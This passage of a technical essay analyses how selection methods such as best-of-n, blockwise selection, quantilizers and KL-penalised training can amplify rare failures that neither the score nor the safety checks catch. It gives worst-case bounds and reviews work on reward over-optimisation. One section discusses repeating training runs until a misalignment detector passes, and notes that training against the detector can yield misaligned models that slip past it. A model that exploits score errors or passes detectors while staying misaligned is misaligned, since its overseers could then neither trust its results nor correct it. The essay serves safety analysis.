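Biologists have studied the same question in natural populations. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines the information that selection has put into a population as the KL divergence, in bits, between the population's distribution under selection and its distribution under neutral evolution. Neutral evolution has the same mutation and random inheritance but no selection.

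Like the bound from selection weights, their proof adds up divergences by the chain rule, here over generations, and then discards everything but the final population. If a population has N members, each with k parents chosen under selection, the information gained in one generation is therefore at most

k × N × C,

where C is the average KL divergence between choosing a parent by fitness and choosing one at random. If only the fitter half reproduces, C is one bit. This is the calculation that gave 277 nats for the drafts with two parents.

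Hledík and colleagues extend the comparison to genetic algorithms, where N is the number of candidates the program has to score. They note that very strong selection speeds up progress early on but reduces it in the long term, because it removes the variety that later generations need.

Older limits were much stricter. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a result from a 1995 paper that a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation if each pair of parents has N offspring on average. In a stable population, two of those N offspring survive to replace their parents, so the limit equals log₂(1/p) for a filter with pass probability p = 2/N. In David MacKay's 1999 model, by contrast, a species gains roughly one bit per generation through mutation alone when half the offspring survive, but with recombination it can gain around √G bits per generation, where G is the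 genome size in bits. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is up to 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden replies that MacKay's model is unrealistic because it adds up the effects of separate genes on fitness, whereas most biological functions need many parts to work together. But Worden concedes that the mathematics in the 1995 paper was not rigorous. For asexual reproduction, the argument from lines of descent supports a limit of one bit per generation when half the population breeds, but it doesn't extend to recombination, because an individual then has many ancestors. Hledík and colleagues attribute the stricter limits to calculations that leave out chance. In their model, weak selection on a finite population can gain up to N bits for each bit of cost C, and the ratio falls to one only when selection is so strong that a favoured gene takes over in a single generation.

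Their results also show how loose a bound summed over many generations can become. In one simulation, a population of 40 with 1,000 genes reached a balance between selection and mutation, with selection maintaining about 88 bits of information. The cost C was 0.0012 bits per generation, so with two parents per individual the bound grew by 0.096 bits each generation. Over the 200,000 generations they used to measure this balance, the bound grew by about 19,200 bits while the information stayed at about 88 bits.

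## How much selection can amplify a rare failure

Let A be the set of outputs that fail in a way that neither the score nor the safety specification catches, such as programs that pass every test but contain a security flaw. Suppose a draw from the base distribution P is in A with probability one in a million. Selection will make these outputs more likely if they tend to score well, even though nobody intends it to.

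### The worst case

Best-of-1000 can return a failing output only if at least one of its 1,000 draws fails, so

Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001.

The probability reaches this limit of one in a thousand if failing outputs score higher than all others. If they are spread evenly across the top 10% of scores, selection makes them only ten times as likely. If they score no differently from other outputs, their probability stays at one in a million.

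Selecting at every step is riskier. With ten blocks of best-of-4, the density ratio can reach 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million. Multiplying this by a base failure rate of one in a million gives about 1.05. Since this is above 1, the max-divergence bound puts no limit on the probability of failure.

The true worst case is lower, because only extremely rare outputs have density ratios near 4¹⁰. Each block has a rank between 0 and 1, as in the derivation for best-of-n. Selection favours outputs with a high product of ranks, so the worst failure set consists of the outputs with the highest products. The negative logarithm of a block's rank is exponentially distributed, with mean 1 under P and mean 1/4 after best-of-4. The sum of these values over ten blocks falls below 1.277 with probability one in a million under P and about 3.6% after selection.

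The failure can therefore become 36 times as likely as under best-of-1000. The largest setting in Son and colleagues' experiments used 16 blocks with 16 candidates each, for which the same calculation gives a worst-case failure probability above 99.99%.

### What a KL bound leaves open

A limit on KL divergence also limits the failure, but much less tightly. For any function f of the output,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(f)].

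Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this entropy inequality to bound rewards. To bound a failure, let f equal log(1/P(A)) on failing outputs and 0 on all others. The average of exp(f) under P is then P(A) × 1/P(A) + 1 − P(A), which is less than 2. The left-hand side is Q(A) log(1/P(A)), so

Q(A) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + log 2] / log(1/P(A)).

Best-of-1000 has a KL divergence of at most 5.91 nats, and log(1/P(A)) is 13.82, so the KL bound limits the probability of failure after selection to about 48%. The density ratio gives a limit of about 0.1%, which is about 480 times tighter.

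Rényi divergence of order 2 gives a limit between these two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Q(A)² is at most P(A) times the average squared density ratio under P. For best-of-n, that average is at most n²/(2n − 1).

| Basis of the limit | Best-of-1000 | Ten blocks of best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 48% | 51% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Max-divergence | 0.1% | none |
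| Exact worst case | 0.1% | 3.6% |

A better proof using only KL divergence could not lower the 48% bound much. A distribution that raises the failure rate to 47.8%, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged, has a KL divergence of 5.91 nats. Best-of-1000 can't produce that distribution, but a developer who knows only the KL divergence can't rule it out. KL divergence alone guarantees a failure rate of at most one in a thousand only if it is below 0.0059 nats, a thousandth of the value for best-of-1000.

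### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a selection rule that bounds the density ratio. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the main guarantee that a quantilizer picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution, and one picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

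The proof takes one line. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as under P, so for any cost c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(y)c(y) = E_P[c]/q.

The guarantee holds even if the developer doesn't know the cost. If the one-in-a-million failure would cost $10 million, the expected cost per output is $10 under the base distribution and at most $10,000 under a quantilizer with q = 0.001. The guarantee also doesn't require knowing where the top fraction begins. If software draws 1,000 candidates and picks one at random from the best ten, each candidate has at most a 1/10 chance of being selected, so the density ratio is at most 1,000 × 1/10 = 100.

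*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee of this kind than the quantilizer. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action with the largest density ratio, so the guarantee depends only on that ratio. Among distributions that keep the ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility because it puts as much probability as this limit allows on the actions with the highest utility.

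The guarantee requires that the effects the utility function leaves out can only do harm, or at least have limited benefits. Suppose half of the ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the utility function ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from that half and loses 100 on average. Carey shows that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

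Carey's experiments compared quantilizers with imitation and reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. Reinforcement learning exploited the rewards in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the true objective. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on a hopping task, clearly beat imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These quantilizers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

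### Objections to relying on the base distribution

MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends strongly on its base distribution. If P fails one time in a hundred, a hundredfold increase could make failure certain. The same problem arises when good outputs are rarer than bad ones. A task that P solves once in a billion attempts needs q near one in a billion, and the bound then no longer limits a one-in-a-million failure. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that P already performs well fairly often.

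Another objection is that a system told to do well, but not as well as possible, might build a system that maximises. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation would be bizarre under its base distribution P. Quantilizing makes delegation at most 1/q times as likely as it is under P, which is reassuring only if delegation almost never happens under P.

The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires a particular kind of choice at each of ten steps, and each such choice has probability 0.1 under P. The disaster then has a probability of one in ten billion under P. If those choices always rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step makes the disaster certain.

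One reply is to quantilize once over complete plans. This makes the disaster at most ten times as likely, but the system can no longer improve each step separately. Another reply is that when each decision causes its own harm and doesn't affect later ones, the expected total harm is at most ten times the base distribution's, however many decisions there are. That total can still be large. Over a million independent requests, best-of-1000 can produce 1,000 failures on average, compared with one from P.

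### Repeating training runs until a detector passes

A developer can also select among whole models. P is then the distribution of models that a training procedure produces, and each draw is a complete training run. Suppose 1% of runs produce a bad model, a misalignment detector passes the models from 10% of runs, and the developer repeats training until a model passes. This selection makes any outcome at most ten times as likely, so at most 10% of passing models are bad.

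That limit holds for any detector, but a detector reaches it only if it passes every bad model. If its verdicts are unrelated to alignment, the share of bad models stays at 1%. The share falls only if good models pass more often than bad ones.

In *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) uses a more pessimistic example. Only 10% of runs produce an aligned model, and the detector is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. By Bayes' rule, half of the passing models are aligned. The pass rate alone wouldn't rule out every passing model being misaligned, because 18% of runs pass and 90% are misaligned.

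MacDermott contrasts this with adding the detector to the training objective. If every misaligned model that fails the detector has a close neighbour that passes, training will probably move to that neighbour, and the chance of alignment will stay at 10%. Counting draws doesn't bound what training can find. Repeated sampling only conditions on a pass, so it can't steer a model towards the detector's mistakes.

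The argument assumes independent runs from a fixed distribution. MacDermott concedes that developers normally use earlier validation results to decide what to try next, which changes the distribution. A commenter adds that training ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case further runs help less. A published reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that some are better used in training and others held back for measurement.

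The bound is tighter when training is expensive, because developers have fewer runs to choose from. A developer who can afford five independent runs and keeps one, by any rule, raises the chance of a bad model from 1% to at most 4.9%.

### When more draws make outputs worse

In 2022, Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the best-of-n formula and found that the reward rose and then fell. This became the standard picture of over-optimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the fall with a bound that uses n directly.

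Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary draws. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

RC/n + √(nε²),

where R is the range of rewards and C is the average density ratio, relative to P, of the comparison policy's own outputs. The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because selection favours outputs that the reward model overrates. It follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the order-2 limit, since the average squared density ratio is at most n. With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at 100 draws. At 10,000 draws the second term reaches 1, the whole range of rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can actually do this badly, apart from logarithmic factors.

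Their experiments used best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and the outcome depended on the reward model. Selection with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%.

Huang and colleagues also propose a method that penalises the chi-squared divergence from P, which keeps the density ratio below a fixed limit. Further draws then only improve the approximation to a fixed target. With the smallest reward model, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, but with the largest its gain was 12.4%, slightly less than that of best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a simpler rule that behaves like best-of-n up to about M draws and doesn't get worse with more.

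The average error doesn't determine whether accuracy will fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest score among correct answers with the highest among incorrect ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions, with correct answers scoring higher on average but incorrect ones varying more. Accuracy rises at first because of the difference in averages, then falls because the widest distribution produces the most extreme scores. The highest scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

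n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this is about 260 draws.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. To address this, they fit two normal distributions to the scores during sampling and stop near the estimated crossover. On problems where accuracy would have fallen, this method improved accuracy and required fewer draws.

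These experiments concern common errors. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a density ratio of 2 is enough to make every returned answer wrong, so a bound based on the number of draws can't rule out the decline. But best-of-1000 still returns a one-in-a-million failure at most one time in a thousand, even if the failure's scores vary far more than those of other outputs.

### How much reward a given divergence can buy

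The entropy inequality also limits how far selection can raise an average score. Let f be t times the amount by which an output's score r exceeds the base average. If the scores of ordinary draws have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then log E_P[exp(f)] is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing the inequality by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2,

and choosing the best t gives σ√(2KL). This is the general form of Mroueh's limit for best-of-n. It holds for training and selection alike, so no better algorithm can exceed it. At 5.91 nats, the average score can rise by at most 3.44 standard deviations.

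If the tails are somewhat heavier (sub-gamma), Mroueh's bound has an extra term, c × KL, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = c = 1, the bound at a KL of 5.91 nats rises from 3.44 to 9.35.

With much heavier tails, KL divergence doesn't limit the gain at all. Suppose the chance that an ordinary output scores above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, so the average score is 2. Outputs that score above a million then have probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in a thousand produces a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats but increases the average score to about 2,000. If those scores are errors, a model can have a huge apparent reward, a tiny divergence and no real improvement. Yano and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues (2024), who argue that a KL penalty can't eliminate this problem.

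Best-of-n is safer here because its density ratio is limited. In the same example, best-of-1000 raises the average score only to about 56. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ) when the chance of a score exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). It concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failures that KL-penalised reinforcement learning can suffer with such scores.

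Mroueh's bound describes the score being optimised, and a real improvement also depends on the data behind that score. Aouad and colleagues study reward models trained on M comparisons between pairs of responses. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Divergence beyond about log(pM) therefore can't bring further real gains, though it can still amplify errors.

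They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgement. For their smallest reward model, the best true reward under best-of-n closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. Log M fit almost as well (0.990), and √M fit much worse (0.803). These results support very slow growth in the best true reward with more data, but for this model they barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms.

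### Equal KL divergence with unequal risk

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model until its KL divergence from the original is 5.91 nats, the formula's value for best-of-1000. The trained model and best-of-1000 sampling have very different worst cases, even though they may look equally close to the original.

The optimum of training with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution, proportional to P(y)exp(βr(y)), which depends on the size of score differences. If all acceptable outputs score the same and the one-in-a-million failures score about 13.7/β higher, the tilted distribution fails 47.8% of the time, and its KL divergence from P is 5.91 nats. Best-of-1000 uses only the ranking, so it fails at most 0.1% of the time, however large the score gap.

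Training can also increase KL divergence without raising the failure rate. Suppose a model learns to begin every reply with a greeting that the original used once in 368 replies, and changes nothing else. Its KL divergence from the original is again 5.91 nats, but if the greeting is unrelated to the failure, the failure rate is still one in a million.

Measuring the trained model's KL divergence can't distinguish between these cases. A thousandfold increase in the failure rate may also add only 0.0059 nats to the divergence, which sampling noise could easily hide in an estimate from a few thousand sampled replies.
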